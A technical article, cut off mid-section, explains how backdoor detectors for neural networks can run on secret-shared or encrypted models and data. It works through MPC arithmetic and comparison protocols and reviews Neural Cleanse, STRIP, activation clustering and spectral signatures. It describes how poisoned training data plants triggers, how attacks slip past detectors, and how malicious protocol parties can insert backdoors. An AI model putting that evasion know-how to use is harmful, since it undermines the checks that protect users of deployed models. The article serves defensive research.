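# Running backdoor detectors on encrypted or secret-shared models and data

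## How can parties compute on data that none of them can see?

Secure multi-party computation (MPC) is a branch of cryptography that lets several parties compute a function of their private inputs and learn nothing beyond the agreed output. It is useful to hospitals because privacy law often keeps them from pooling patient records. In January 2024, a hospital in Munich and another in Rome ran joint statistics on 48 patients with metastases of the adrenal gland without showing each other any records. As Ballhausen, Corradini and colleagues describe in *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (2024), three servers held the data in pieces, and the researcher who queried them received only aggregates. Computing a median over both hospitals' data took 0.85 seconds.

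Suppose that twenty hospitals go further and train a diagnostic model on scans that stay hidden in the same way. One hospital tampers with its data by adding a small bright square to the corner of some scans and labelling those scans "healthy". The trained model behaves normally on ordinary scans but classifies any scan with the square as healthy. A backdoor is planted behaviour like this that appears only when an input carries a chosen pattern, called the trigger. Researchers measure the attack by its success rate, the share of inputs with the trigger for which the model gives the attacker's answer.

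*Contamination Attacks and Mitigation in Multi-Party Machine Learning* (2019) warned that a single malicious party can contaminate a jointly trained model. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) tested an attacker who controlled one of 20 data owners in a training run under MPC. The backdoor reached a success rate of 100%, and the usual accuracy figures did not reveal it.

If the scans were visible, the other nineteen hospitals could inspect them or run a backdoor detector, which checks a model, its inputs or its training data for a backdoor. Under MPC, the detector must itself run as a cryptographic protocol on numbers that no party can read, so the computations it can practically perform depend on how such protocols add and multiply.

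### Shares and sums

The simplest technique is additive secret sharing. It does all arithmetic modulo 2^ℓ, keeping only the remainder after division by 2^ℓ. To share a secret x between two servers, its owner picks x₀ uniformly at random from 0 to 2^ℓ − 1, sends it to the first server, and sends x₁ = x − x₀ mod 2^ℓ to the second. The shares add up to x modulo 2^ℓ, but each share alone is uniformly random and carries no information about x. Real systems often use ℓ = 32 or 64, but a small example can use ℓ = 8, so that arithmetic is modulo 256. The number 7 can then be split into the shares 200 and 63, because their sum, 263, leaves the remainder 7. Sharing 7 again with a new random number might give 12 and 251.

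The parties open a value when they combine their shares to learn it. A protocol opens as little as possible, ideally only the final output.

Negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, so 251 stands for −5. For fractions, *Leveraging Multi-Party Computation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Jiang, 2026) uses the common convention of multiplying the number by 2^p, dropping any remaining fractional part, and sharing the resulting integer. Each time the parties multiply two of these integers, they have to divide the result by 2^p to restore the scale, which introduces small errors.

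The servers can add secrets without communicating. Let the second secret be y = 5, with shares 90 and 171. The first server adds its two shares and gets 290, which is 34 modulo 256. The second gets 234. These are valid shares of 12, since 34 + 234 = 268, which is 12 modulo 256. To multiply a secret by a public constant, each server multiplies its own share by that constant. Matrix multiplication works the same way if the weights are public. In *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026), each server applies the known weight matrix to its share of the input, so the network's linear layers need no interaction.

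### Multiplying two secrets

The product of two shared values is harder, because it contains terms that mix the servers' shares:

(x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁) = x₀y₀ + x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + x₁y₁

The first server can compute x₀y₀ and the second can compute x₁y₁. Neither can compute x₀y₁ or x₁y₀ without a number that it must not see.

The standard solution goes back to a 1991 paper by Beaver. Before the computation starts, the servers receive shares of three numbers, a, b and c = a·b, where a and b are random and no server knows them. This is a Beaver triple. To multiply x by y, the servers open the differences d = x − a and e = y − b. Opening them is safe: a is uniformly random, so x − a is uniformly random too, whatever x may be. Substituting x = d + a and y = e + b gives

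xy = c + d·b + e·a + d·e

Now that d and e are public, every term on the right is either public or a shared value times a public number, so the servers can finish the computation locally. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Machine Learning* (2020) explains that one server, chosen arbitrarily, adds the public term d·e, because it must enter the sum only once.

For x = 7 and y = 5, take the triple (3, 10, 30), with these shares modulo 256:

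| Secret | Value | First server | Second server |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 7 | 200 | 63 |
| y | 5 | 90 | 171 |
| a | 3 | 100 | 159 |
| b | 10 | 50 | 216 |
| c | 30 | 77 | 209 |

The first server sends its share of x − a, which is 200 − 100 = 100, and the second sends 63 − 159 = −96, which is 160 modulo 256. The shares add to 260, so both servers learn d = 4. They likewise learn e = 251, or −5. The first server then computes 77 + 4·50 − 5·100 − 4·5 = −243, which is 13 modulo 256, and the second computes 209 + 4·216 − 5·159 = 278, which is 22. These results add to 35, the same as the calculation without shares, 30 + 4·10 − 5·3 − 4·5 = 35.

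Each triple can be used for only one multiplication. *Flash* (2024), a protocol for running image classifiers on private inputs, notes that all material of this kind is single-use. If the servers reused a = 3 to mask a secret 9, they would open 6 where they had earlier opened 4, revealing that the two secrets differ by 2. A large computation therefore needs many triples. A trusted dealer can supply them, or the parties can produce them themselves using encryption. In *MPC-enabled Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training against Malicious Attack* (2020), the parties combine encryptions of their shares of a into an encryption of a, and each party then multiplies that ciphertext by its own share of b.

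The parties can evaluate any polynomial using addition and multiplication. A backdoor detector, however, mainly needs to compare numbers, and comparison has no simple polynomial formula. *Fast and Private Inference of Deep Neural Networks by Co-designing Activation Functions* (2023) describes the usual workarounds, which are to convert the shares into shares of single bits or to switch to garbled circuits, and both add overhead.

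### What a protocol costs

On an ordinary computer the running time of a program depends mostly on how many operations it performs. Under MPC two properties of the network come in as well:

time ≈ rounds × latency + traffic ÷ bandwidth + local computation

A round is one exchange of messages that must finish before the next step can start, and latency is the time that exchange takes. *A Performance and Resource Consumption Assessment of Secure Multiparty Computation* (2018) describes a protocol as alternating between local work and communication. Because the parties send in parallel, each round lasts as long as the slowest pair takes, so one hospital with a poor connection delays all the others.

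One Beaver multiplication takes one round. A million also take one round if none depends on the result of another, because the servers can open all the differences in a single batch. With 64-bit numbers, each server sends two 8-byte values per multiplication, or 16 megabytes for the million, which takes about 0.13 seconds over a one-gigabit-per-second link.

Multiplying eight secrets one after another takes seven rounds, but multiplying them in pairs, then the results in pairs, takes only three. *Low-Latency Privacy-Preserving Deep Learning Design via Secure MPC* (2024) reduces any such product to a single round with an extended triple, but traffic then grows exponentially with the number of factors, because the parties need shares of the product of every non-empty subset of the masks. Eight factors require 255 shared values, compared with 21 for seven ordinary triples. Rounds and traffic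 can often be traded for each other in this way, and the better choice depends on the network.

The running time of these computations can depend heavily on network delay. In *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2026) calculate that one exact method for dividing a shared number by a power of two, which needs 309 sequential rounds, would take 30.9 milliseconds on a local network, or 0.1 milliseconds per round. Between two cities, with 40 milliseconds per exchange, the same rounds would take more than 12 seconds, even though they send very little data.

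The parties can do some of the work, such as making triples, before the inputs are known. This is called preprocessing, and the rest is the online phase. A short online phase can follow long preprocessing, so a published online time is incomplete without the preprocessing figures. For one query to BERT-Base, a small language model, Xue and colleagues calculate that a protocol of a common type needs 37.6 gigabytes of prepared material. Distributing it accounts for 37.6 of the 43.9 seconds that the query takes on a local network.

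A model's architecture also affects how much secure computation it needs. When both the weights and the inputs are secret, a dense layer with d inputs and d outputs requires on the order of d² secure multiplications. *HD-cos Networks* (2021) replaces the dense matrices with structured ones and needs only on the order of d. A model's owner may accept this change for speed, but a detector's designer has to work with the model's existing architecture.

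### Encryption and garbled circuits

Homomorphic encryption (HE) also lets a server compute on data it cannot read. One party, the key holder, encrypts its data and sends the ciphertexts to the server, which adds and multiplies them without decrypting. Only the key holder can decrypt the result, so a server that runs a backdoor detector this way cannot read the verdict. HE needs little communication, often one message in each direction, so local computation takes most of the time. The schemes commonly used for neural networks hide each message with a small random error, called noise. Additions increase the noise slightly and multiplications increase it much more, and once it passes a certain bound, decryption returns a wrong value. The noise therefore depends mainly on the multiplicative depth, which is the longest chain of multiplications in which each needs the result of the one before.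 Computing x⁸ by squaring three times has depth 3, while multiplying by x seven times in succession has depth 7. When the noise nears the bound, the server can perform bootstrapping, which runs the decryption procedure under encryption, using an encrypted copy of the secret key, to produce a new ciphertext of the same value with less noise. Bootstrapping is slow, so designers try hard to avoid it. Schemes that offer only additions and multiplications have to approximate a threshold, because it is not a polynomial.

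Garbled circuits, a two-party technique due to Andrew Yao, compute on bits. The parties write the function as a circuit of logic gates. One party, the garbler, picks two random labels for every wire, one for 0 and one for 1. For each gate, it encrypts the correct output label under each of the four possible pairs of input labels and shuffles the four ciphertexts. The other party, the evaluator, holds exactly one label per input wire, so it can decrypt exactly one of the four ciphertexts. This gives it an output label without revealing which bit the label stands for. It continues gate by gate to the end of the circuit. The evaluator gets the labels for its own input through oblivious transfer, a protocol in which the receiver picks one of two items and the sender does not find out which. The number of rounds stays constant however deep the circuit is, so garbled circuits suit comparisons well.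 The traffic grows with the number of gates, and a multiplication that takes one triple on shares takes hundreds of gates in a garbled circuit.

Practical systems mix these tools. *Flash*, for instance, uses HE for the convolutions of an image classifier and draws on secret sharing as well.

### Who might cheat

How well all of these protocols protect the parties from one another depends on what the parties are willing to do. A semi-honest party follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. A malicious party may also deviate from the protocol. In the example above, suppose the second server adds 1 to its message when the two servers open x − a. Both servers then use d = 5, and the formula yields 30 + 5·10 − 5·3 − 5·5 = 40, which is 8 times 5. The second server has changed a secret it cannot read, and the first server cannot detect the change.

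Protocols with malicious security catch this by attaching a tag to every value. In SPDZ2k, the scheme Jiang uses for two parties, the servers hold shares of a random key α, which neither knows, and shares of α·x for each secret x. A server that shifts x by 1 would have to shift the tag by α, which it can only guess. The servers check the tags before accepting an output and abort if one is wrong. A cheating server can still stop the computation, but has only a negligible chance of falsifying it. Malicious security also requires more data. BERT-Base needs 37.6 gigabytes with it and 17.1 with the semi-honest equivalent.

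The choice between semi-honest and malicious security directly affects the risk of backdoors. Chaudhari and colleagues cite work by Escudero and others in which malicious parties took part in a training protocol with only semi-honest security and put a backdoor into the resulting classifier. The attack came through the computation, so the training data could have been clean.

Malicious security does not stop one of the twenty hospitals from poisoning the training data. Cryptographers compare a protocol with an imagined world in which all parties give their inputs to an incorruptible third party, who computes the function and returns the outputs. The protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more than would be possible in that world. But even there, a hospital could submit doctored scans, and the third party would train on them. Jiang puts the validity of inputs outside the traditional definition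 and introduces the term "Malicious² Security" for protocols that resist both dishonest computation and poisoned contributions. *Helen* (2019), a maliciously secure system for training linear models, likewise treats poisoning as a separate problem and leaves it to separate defences.

The protocol also assumes that the servers do not collude, which no tag can check. If the two servers in the example combine their shares, they can read everything. Some three-server schemes give each server two of three shares, which makes multiplication more efficient, but any two servers can then reconstruct the secret. Whether the assumption holds depends on the institutions that run the servers. In the 2024 pilot, these were the hospital in Rome, the university hospital in Munich, and the University of Munich, which served as the neutral third party despite its close ties to the university hospital.

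### Three settings

Backdoors and hidden data meet in three settings, and a detector faces a different task in each.

The hospitals' case involves training on secret-shared data. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024), a system for tracing poisoning back to its source, describes this setting. Data owners split their datasets among a few servers, which train the model under MPC and pass it on, still in shares, to the organisations that will operate it. Clients later submit private queries. Nobody holds a readable copy of the training data or the model. The likely attacker is a data owner, or several acting together, and Rose and colleagues note that stealthy attacks require control of less than 1% of the training set. A server could also be corrupt, and Chaudhari and colleagues allow for an attacker who controls some owners and some servers at once. If the parties release the finished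 model to everyone, as they agree to do in *Helen*, anyone can examine it with an ordinary detector. If it stays in shares, even inspecting the weights requires an MPC protocol.

In federated learning, each client trains on its own records and sends a model update to a central server, which combines the updates into a new global model and sends that back. Because updates reveal a lot about the data behind them, many systems add secure aggregation, a protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates. One method adds random masks that sum to zero. If three clients hold the updates 4, −2 and 5 and add the masks 17, −30 and 13, the server receives 21, −32 and 18, whose sum is the correct 7. A malicious client can poison its local data or send a doctored update. If the third client sends an update of 50 instead of 5, the server gets a sum of 52 and cannot tell which client is responsible.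 *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018) states that secure aggregation makes its attack easier, because the server can neither detect an anomalous update nor trace it to a participant. The server can still see the global model in the clear.

The third setting is inference on encrypted inputs. A client wants a prediction from an existing model without revealing the input, so it encrypts the input or splits it between two servers. A provider holds the model, usually unencrypted, and only the client learns the prediction. The backdoor was planted before the protocol began, by the provider, an outside supplier of the model, or someone who contributed training data. The trigger arrives with the query. Sometimes the client is the attacker's accomplice, as when a malware writer submits a program to a malware classifier and wants it to pass. The provider then wants to screen inputs it cannot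 read. In other cases the client is the victim and wants to examine a model that the provider will not show. If the weights are public, as in the drug-target system, the client can examine the model by ordinary means, and only screening the inputs requires cryptography.

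## What does a backdoor detector need to see?

Inspecting the hidden data as they are cannot reveal a backdoor, although it would take less computation than any other check. Each server in the hospitals' training run could average its millions of shares of model weights, plot them or train a classifier on them, but the results would not show whether the model has a backdoor.

### Why shares and ciphertexts carry no signal

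A single share is uniformly random whatever the secret is, because for each secret exactly one value of the owner's random number produces any given share. In the earlier example, the secret 7 produced the share 63, but 8 or 251 would have been just as likely to produce it. The same holds for all the weights together, because the owner draws a new random number for each one. One server's shares of a backdoored model therefore have exactly the same distribution as its shares of a clean model. If a test on those shares flags 30% of backdoored models, it also flags 30% of clean ones, however much computing power it uses.

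Ciphertexts are slightly different. Someone with unlimited computing power could try every key, so encryption only has to resist feasible attacks. In the standard definition, an attacker chooses two messages of equal length, receives an encryption of one of them, picked by a fair coin flip, and guesses which it is. The scheme is secure if no feasible attack does noticeably better than 50%.

Even a poor detector that could flag backdoored models from their ciphertext alone would break the encryption. Suppose it flagged 60% of encrypted backdoored models and 50% of encrypted clean ones. An attacker could submit one clean and one backdoored model with the same architecture, receive an encryption of one chosen at random, and guess "backdoored" if the detector flagged it. The guess would be right 60% of the time for the backdoored model and 50% of the time for the clean one, or 55% overall, whereas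 secure encryption would keep it very close to 50%.

Kanpak, Sav and Küpçü (2026) design around this limit in *HE-OFT*. In their system, several organisations jointly fine-tune a classifier whose shared part exists only as a ciphertext. The server cannot inspect a value, compare it with another or branch on it, so it cannot combine the contributions using a rule that depends on their contents. The system still makes one decision about hidden data. The organisations estimate under encryption which of two ways of using the finished classifier is better, and decrypt only the index of the better one.

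With a backdoor detector, the parties can again either run its steps inside the protocol or open some value and continue in the clear. To choose, they need to know what the steps are.

Four detectors from 2018 and 2019 cover the main things a detector can read: the model, an incoming input, and the training data. Later work has improved on all four but still uses them as baselines. STRIP, for example, is among the three most common baselines in the 183 papers on backdoor defences surveyed in *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025).

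### Neural Cleanse

Making a clean model call every scan healthy requires changing a large part of each image, but in a backdoored model, changing a small square is enough. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, presents a detector that measures how much images must change for the model to assign them each label. The detector needs the model and a set of clean, correctly labelled images.

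A candidate trigger consists of a pattern Δ, which is an image of the same size as the input x, and a mask m with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel. Applying it gives

x′ = (1 − m)·x + m·Δ

Where m is 1, the pattern replaces the pixel, and where m is 0, the pixel stays as it was. For each label t, the detector then searches for the m and Δ that minimise

ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ·|m|

over the clean images. Here f(x′) is the model's prediction and ℓ is the cross-entropy loss, which is small when the model assigns x′ to t with high probability. |m| is the sum of the mask values, so the second term favours small triggers.

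Each step of the search applies the current trigger to a batch of images, runs the model forwards, and runs it backwards to find how the loss changes with each pixel of m and Δ. The Adam optimiser then adjusts both, scaling its steps by running averages of the gradients and their squares. During the search, the program raises or lowers λ to keep more than 99% of the images misclassified as t. Wang and colleagues continue until the search converges. *Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) uses 1,000 steps per label, or 10,000 forward and backward passes for a model with ten labels.

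The result is one mask size per label, and an outlier test decides whether any is suspiciously small. Suppose that a diagnostic model has seven labels, and that the search returns a size of 12 for "healthy" and sizes of 80, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 110 for six diseases. The median is 95. The absolute differences from it are 83, 15, 5, 0, 5, 10 and 15, and the median of these, the median absolute deviation (MAD), is 10. The anomaly index of a label is

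|size − median| ÷ (1.4826 · MAD)

where the constant makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. "Healthy" has an index of 83 ÷ 14.826, or 5.6. The detector flags a label if its index exceeds 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

In the original tests, all six backdoored models had an index above 3 and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. But in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels, the test also flagged 23 labels that nobody had attacked. The recovered triggers can help a reviewer interpret such results, though they may not resemble the attacker's trigger. In four models with a white square as the trigger, the search found a similar, slightly smaller shape in the same place, but in two models with a different kind of attack, it found a much smaller pattern elsewhere in the image that worked just as well.

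The search took 5.2 hours for the 1,283 labels on one GPU, and Wang and colleagues report up to 17 days for more complicated models. To save time, they pause the search once the list of the 100 labels with the smallest masks has largely settled, then finish it only for those labels and 100 random others, which reduced the time from 5.2 hours to 1.3. This shortcut relies on reading intermediate results, which parties to an MPC protocol cannot do without opening them.

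### STRIP

*STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) checks individual inputs while the model is in use. It blends the incoming image separately with each of N clean images and runs the model on every blend. A handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and a 0 normally produces varying predictions. If the 8 carries a trigger for the label 7, the model predicts 7 every time.

The detector scores this with the average entropy of the predictions:

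H = −(1/N) · Σₙ Σᵢ yₙᵢ · log₂ yₙᵢ

where yₙᵢ is the probability that the model assigns to class i for the n-th blend. A prediction spread evenly over ten classes has an entropy of 3.32 bits, while one that gives 99% to one class and 1% to another has 0.08. A low H means that the input probably contains a trigger. Gao and colleagues describe H as the randomness of the predicted classes, but the formula averages the uncertainty within each prediction. A model that confidently assigned every blend to a different class would also get a low score. The formula needs a logarithm for every class and every blend, so with ten classes and N = 100, one query takes 1,000 logarithms.

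The defender has no examples of the trigger, so they set the threshold using only clean inputs. They compute H for many clean inputs, fit a normal distribution, and choose a false-alarm rate, which is the share of clean inputs wrongly rejected. For one model trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, clean inputs had a mean H of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. A 1% false-alarm rate put the threshold at 0.28, and none of the 2,000 images with triggers exceeded it. When the trigger was a small square on handwritten digits, 1.85% of triggered images got through at the same false-alarm rate. With a large, semi-transparent trigger, the highest H for a triggered image was 0.0024 and the lowest for a clean image was 0.0035. A threshold can still separate the two groups, but small errors in computing the logarithms could close the gap.

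For traffic signs, ten blends were enough. The check took 6.1 milliseconds, compared with 4.6 for an ordinary prediction, because a GPU can process the ten blends as a batch. Batching helps only partly in MPC, because the number of rounds stays the same but the traffic for running the model grows about tenfold.

STRIP relies on the trigger working on any image. An attacker can instead train a backdoor that responds only when the trigger appears on images of certain classes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that STRIP appears ineffective against such backdoors if the defender has no triggered examples.

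### Two detectors that read the training data

The other hospitals would also like to know which scans are poisoned. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) builds on the observation that a backdoored model can reach the same answer from different features, using the tissue in an ordinary healthy scan and the square in a poisoned one. This difference appears in the activations of the last hidden layer, the numbers from which the model computes its answer.

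Activation clustering first trains the model on the untrusted data. It then runs every training example through the model, records the activations and groups them by label. Within each group, it reduces the activations to about ten numbers per example using independent component analysis, which searches for statistically independent directions in the data. Finally, k-means divides the group into two clusters. It starts with two centres, assigns each example to the nearer one, moves each centre to the mean of its examples, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing.

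As *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out, k-means produces two clusters whether or not there is any poison. Chen and colleagues propose three ways to tell whether the split means anything:

- **Relative size.** Clean classes tend to split roughly in half, while in a poisoned class the smaller cluster contains about as many examples as the attacker added. But some clean classes split 30 to 70, which looks the same as a class with 30% poison.
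- **Silhouette score.** For each example, let a be its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and b its average distance to the other cluster. The score is the average of (b − a) ÷ max(a, b). Clean classes scored at most 0.11 and most poisoned ones at least 0.15, but two poisoned classes scored only 0.10 and 0.09.
- **Exclusionary reclassification.** The defender trains a new model without the suspicious cluster and uses it to classify that cluster. Clean examples mostly get their original label back, while poisoned ones mostly get the label of the class they came from. This worked best, but requires a second training run.

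On handwritten digits with 10% poison, clustering the model's activations separated poisoned from clean examples with nearly 100% accuracy. Clustering the raw pixels achieved only 58.6%, so the detector needs the activations.

Chen and colleagues also expect a person to look at the clusters. For images, they produce a mosaic of the cluster's members and an average image, and for text, they list typical words. In a set of film reviews, the main words in one cluster of reviews labelled negative included "good", "fun" and the attacker's signature, "travelerthehorse", which made the manipulation obvious.

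Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replace the clustering with linear algebra. For each label, they take the feature vectors R(xᵢ) from a late layer of the model, subtract their mean R̂, and stack the results into a matrix. They then compute its top right singular vector v, which is the direction in which the features vary most. If a group contains enough poison, and the poison lies far enough from the clean examples, v points roughly from one to the other. Each example gets the outlier score

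τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)²

The detector removes the examples with the highest scores and trains the model again from scratch.

Tran and colleagues prove a condition under which this works. Let ε be the poisoned fraction of the group, less than one half, and let σ² bound the variance of both the clean and the poisoned features in every direction. The clean and poisoned features are separable if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε. Meeting this condition requires means about 11σ apart with 5% poison and about 24σ apart with 1%. They did not try to find the best constants, but the formula shows why smaller amounts of poison are harder to find.

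The number of examples to remove depends on the defender's estimate of how many the attacker could have poisoned. If the estimate is 250 per label, the detector removes 1.5 times as many, or 375, from every label. CIFAR-10 has ten labels, so it removes 3,750 images. If only one label contains poison, at least 3,500 of them are clean. The procedure outputs a ranking with a cut-off set by this count, and it doesn't use a score threshold or determine whether an attack took place.

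Standard methods find v by repeated multiplication, which converges faster the more the top singular value exceeds the second. The two values were 1,884 and 1,031 in one poisoned class, and 1,194 and 1,116 in one clean class. A program that stops when v no longer changes would tend to finish sooner on the poisoned class, so its running time would reveal something about the data.

### How these detectors fare now

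The early results came mostly from tests on small images with conspicuous triggers. Abad and colleagues ran more than 3,000 experiments with newer attacks, larger datasets and several architectures. Neural Cleanse still detected models with simple patch triggers, but missed successful attacks by Narcissus, which poisons images without changing their labels. After spectral signatures had been used to filter the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100, the average attack success rate was still 41% with 0.5% of the training data poisoned and 95% with 20% poisoned.

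The figure for 20% is weaker evidence against spectral signatures than it seems. Each class makes up 1% of CIFAR-100, so if an attacker gives all the poisoned images the same label, they far outnumber the clean images in that class, and the condition ε < ½ no longer holds. Abad and colleagues also used each defence's default settings, which they say probably understates how well several of the defences work. The result for 0.5% is stronger evidence against the method. Spectral signatures are still in use, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies them to models trained on program code.

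Pandey and Ye tested all four detectors and a fifth defence against a simple patch attack, and reported a combined detection rate of 20% at full numerical precision. When they stored the weights as 8-bit integers, the rate fell to zero, although the backdoor still worked more than 99% of the time. The full-precision rate was low partly because the published procedure gives each detector a clean reference dataset. STRIP, activation clustering and spectral signatures look for triggers in the data they receive, and a clean dataset contains none.

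*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) gives the broadest assessment of backdoor detectors. It is the final report of a multi-year programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. The report calls trigger inversion, the approach that Neural Cleanse introduced, arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as models grew, but it required a lot of computation. Statistical analysis of the weights was much faster and needed no inputs, which would make it attractive under MPC, but it became much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues consider the traditional detection methods obsolete for large language models, because there are too many possible text inputs to search. Cryptographers have also constructed backdoors that no efficient inspection can find, even in plaintext. A private version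 of a detector has all these weaknesses too.

### What carries over to hidden data

The table breaks the four detectors down into the kinds of operation that matter for a cryptographic protocol.

| Detector | Data it reads | Linear steps | Non-linear functions | Comparisons and sorts | Data-dependent loops | Human judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Model, clean images | Applying the trigger; network layers forwards and backwards; mask size | Activation functions and derivatives; softmax; logarithm; square root and division in Adam | Success rate against 99%; two medians; index against 2 | Search until convergence, for every label | Viewing the recovered trigger; dismissing false alarms |
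| STRIP | Model outputs, incoming input, clean images | Blending; network layers; averaging | Activation functions; softmax; logarithms | Entropy against a threshold | None once N is fixed | Choosing the false-alarm rate |
| Activation clustering | Model, training data and labels | Network layers; projection; sums for the centres | Activation functions; distances; division by cluster size; component analysis | Grouping by label; nearest centre; size or silhouette threshold | Component analysis; k-means; retraining for one of the tests | Choosing thresholds; viewing mosaics or typical words |
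| Spectral signatures | Model, training data and labels | Network layers; centring; projection onto v | Activation functions; squares; normalising v | Grouping by label; ranking the scores | Search for v; retraining | Estimating the amount of poison; checking removed examples |

The parties can run the linear steps in this column on encrypted or secret-shared inputs with little overhead, because they can batch the additions and multiplications. The squares in the next column are equally easy to compute.

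Meeting the requirements in the data column adds little overhead if the parties already hold the data in shares, as they do in the hospitals' training run. But in federated learning, the server has neither the training examples nor shares of them, so it cannot run activation clustering or spectral signatures. Detectors for that setting, such as FLAME, examine the clients' updates instead.

The remaining non-linear functions, the comparisons and sorts, and the data-dependent loops are hard to run efficiently on encrypted or secret-shared data. Softmax, logarithms, square roots, divisions and comparisons require approximations or special protocols. A loop that stops when its values settle requires someone to learn that they have settled. Grouping examples by label, which is trivial on unprotected data, is difficult when the labels are secret, because no server may learn which example belongs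 to which group. STRIP is the easiest of the four to convert because it has no open-ended loop and makes a single threshold comparison at the end. Neural Cleanse is the hardest because its search repeats the slow operations thousands of times.

Faster protocols do not remove the need for human judgement. The parties can make some judgements in advance. For example, they can agree on a false-alarm rate of 1% for STRIP and let the protocol compute the threshold from secret-shared entropies. But Chen and colleagues chose their silhouette threshold of 0.10 to 0.15 by looking at scores from their own datasets, and hospitals with different data might need to look at scores from their own.

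Under MPC, nobody can review a recovered trigger or a flagged example unless the parties open something. A mosaic of suspicious scans exposes patients' images to the reviewer, even if the flag was a false alarm. A recovered trigger may reveal less, but the search fits it to real scans, and models can learn shortcuts that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that associates cows with grass. The recovered image could therefore be a white square or a pattern from the patients' anatomy, and the hospitals have to decide whether to open it before they know which.

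## How are two secret numbers compared, and why does it take rounds?

The hospitals' detector has to compare numbers that no server can read before the hospitals can decide whether to open a trigger or a flagged scan. STRIP tests whether an entropy is below a threshold, and activation clustering tests which of two centres is nearer to an example. Running the model takes many more comparisons than applying the detector's rules. Many networks use the activation function ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so every ReLU has to test whether a secret number is negative.

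All these tests work by finding the sign of a number. To test whether x is smaller than y, the servers subtract their shares of y from their shares of x and check whether the difference is negative. The subtraction needs no communication, even if y is a secret threshold, but it can overflow. In the eight-bit arithmetic of the earlier examples, −128 is smaller than 1, but their difference, −129, wraps around to 127 and looks positive. *New Primitives for Actively-Secure MPC over Rings*, by Damgård, Escudero and colleagues, avoids this by using only half the range, which for eight bits is −64 to 63. Comparing numbers from the whole range takes about three sign tests instead of one.

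### Why shares do not show the sign

Since negative numbers occupy the upper half of the range, a number is negative exactly when its top bit is 1. The servers store −3 as 253, or 11111101 in binary. If its shares are 100 and 153, their top bits are 0 and 1. The XOR of two bits is 1 when they differ and 0 when they match, so here it is 1, which is the correct sign. But 127 and 126 are also shares of 253, and both have a top bit of 0, so the XOR is 0 and gives the wrong sign. It misses the 1 that carries into the top position because the lower seven bits of the two shares add up to more than 127.

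The sign is therefore the XOR of the two top bits and this carry. Each server knows one of the top bits, but neither can compute the carry alone, because it depends on the lower bits of both shares. Only the bottom bit of a secret has no carry into it, so the bottom bits of the shares already form a sharing of it.

No formula made only of additions and multiplications can test the sign of a number modulo 256. If f is a polynomial with whole-number coefficients, then f(128) − f(0) is always a multiple of 128. A sign test needs f(0) = 0 and f(128) = 1, because 128 stands for −128. The difference would then be 1, and adding or subtracting multiples of 256 can't turn 1 into a multiple of 128. With a prime modulus p, such a formula exists, but its degree can be as high as p − 1. Practical protocols work on the bits instead.

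### Masking the number

*More efficient comparison protocols for MPC* (Malten, Ugurbil and de Vega) surveys the protocols that work for any number of parties. Nearly all of them reduce the problem to comparing a public number with a random secret number whose bits the parties hold in shares. The protocol below is a simplified version of Damgård and colleagues' protocol.

Suppose STRIP computes an entropy of 0.10 for an incoming scan, and the threshold is 0.28. With four fractional bits, the servers multiply both numbers by 16 and drop the fractional part, which gives 1 and 4. The difference is x = −3, and the servers have to find out that x is negative without learning its value.

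During preprocessing, the servers obtain shares modulo 256 of a random number r between 0 and 255, along with shares of each of its eight bits. Each bit is shared as two random-looking bits whose XOR is the secret bit, which is additive sharing modulo 2. In this example, r is 100.

Each server adds its shares of x and r, and the servers then open the sum, z = −3 + 100 = 97. The random r hides x, just as the triple hides the factors in a Beaver multiplication. For example, x = 47 and r = 50 would also give z = 97.

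Now x = z − r, where z is public and the servers hold the bits of r in shares. In binary, the two numbers are

z = 97 = 0 1100001
r = 100 = 0 1100100

The top bit of z − r is the XOR of the top bits of z and r and the borrow from the lower seven bits. If z′ and r′ are the numbers formed by those lower bits, the borrow is 1 exactly when z′ is smaller than r′. Here 97 is smaller than 100, so the borrow is 1, the sign bit is 0 ⊕ 0 ⊕ 1 = 1, and x is negative. If r were 50, there would be no borrow and the sign bit would be 0, which is correct because 97 − 50 = 47 is positive.

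The servers don't know r, so they can't directly check whether 97 is smaller than 100. But one of the two numbers is now public, and they hold the other, r, as separate secret bits. Early protocols instead broke x into bits during the online phase, which Malten and colleagues describe as resource-intensive.

The random number is shared both as an integer and bit by bit. Escudero, Ghosh and colleagues call such a number an edaBit in *Improved Primitives for MPC over Mixed Arithmetic-Binary Circuits*. To make one, each server picks its own random number and shares it in both forms. The servers then add the shared integers locally and add the shared bits with a binary adder run under MPC, so no server knows the total.

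A malicious server could share bits that do not match its integer, which would give wrong signs later and might let a poisoned scan pass the detector. To catch this, the servers open a random sample of the numbers each server contributed, shuffle the rest into small groups, and check the numbers in each group against one another. For a batch of more than a million numbers, groups of three are enough to keep the chance of undetected cheating at about 2⁻⁴⁰.

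### Finding the borrow in a few rounds

To see which of two binary numbers is larger, a person would look for the highest position where they differ. The servers can organise this search as a tree. For each position, they need two bits:

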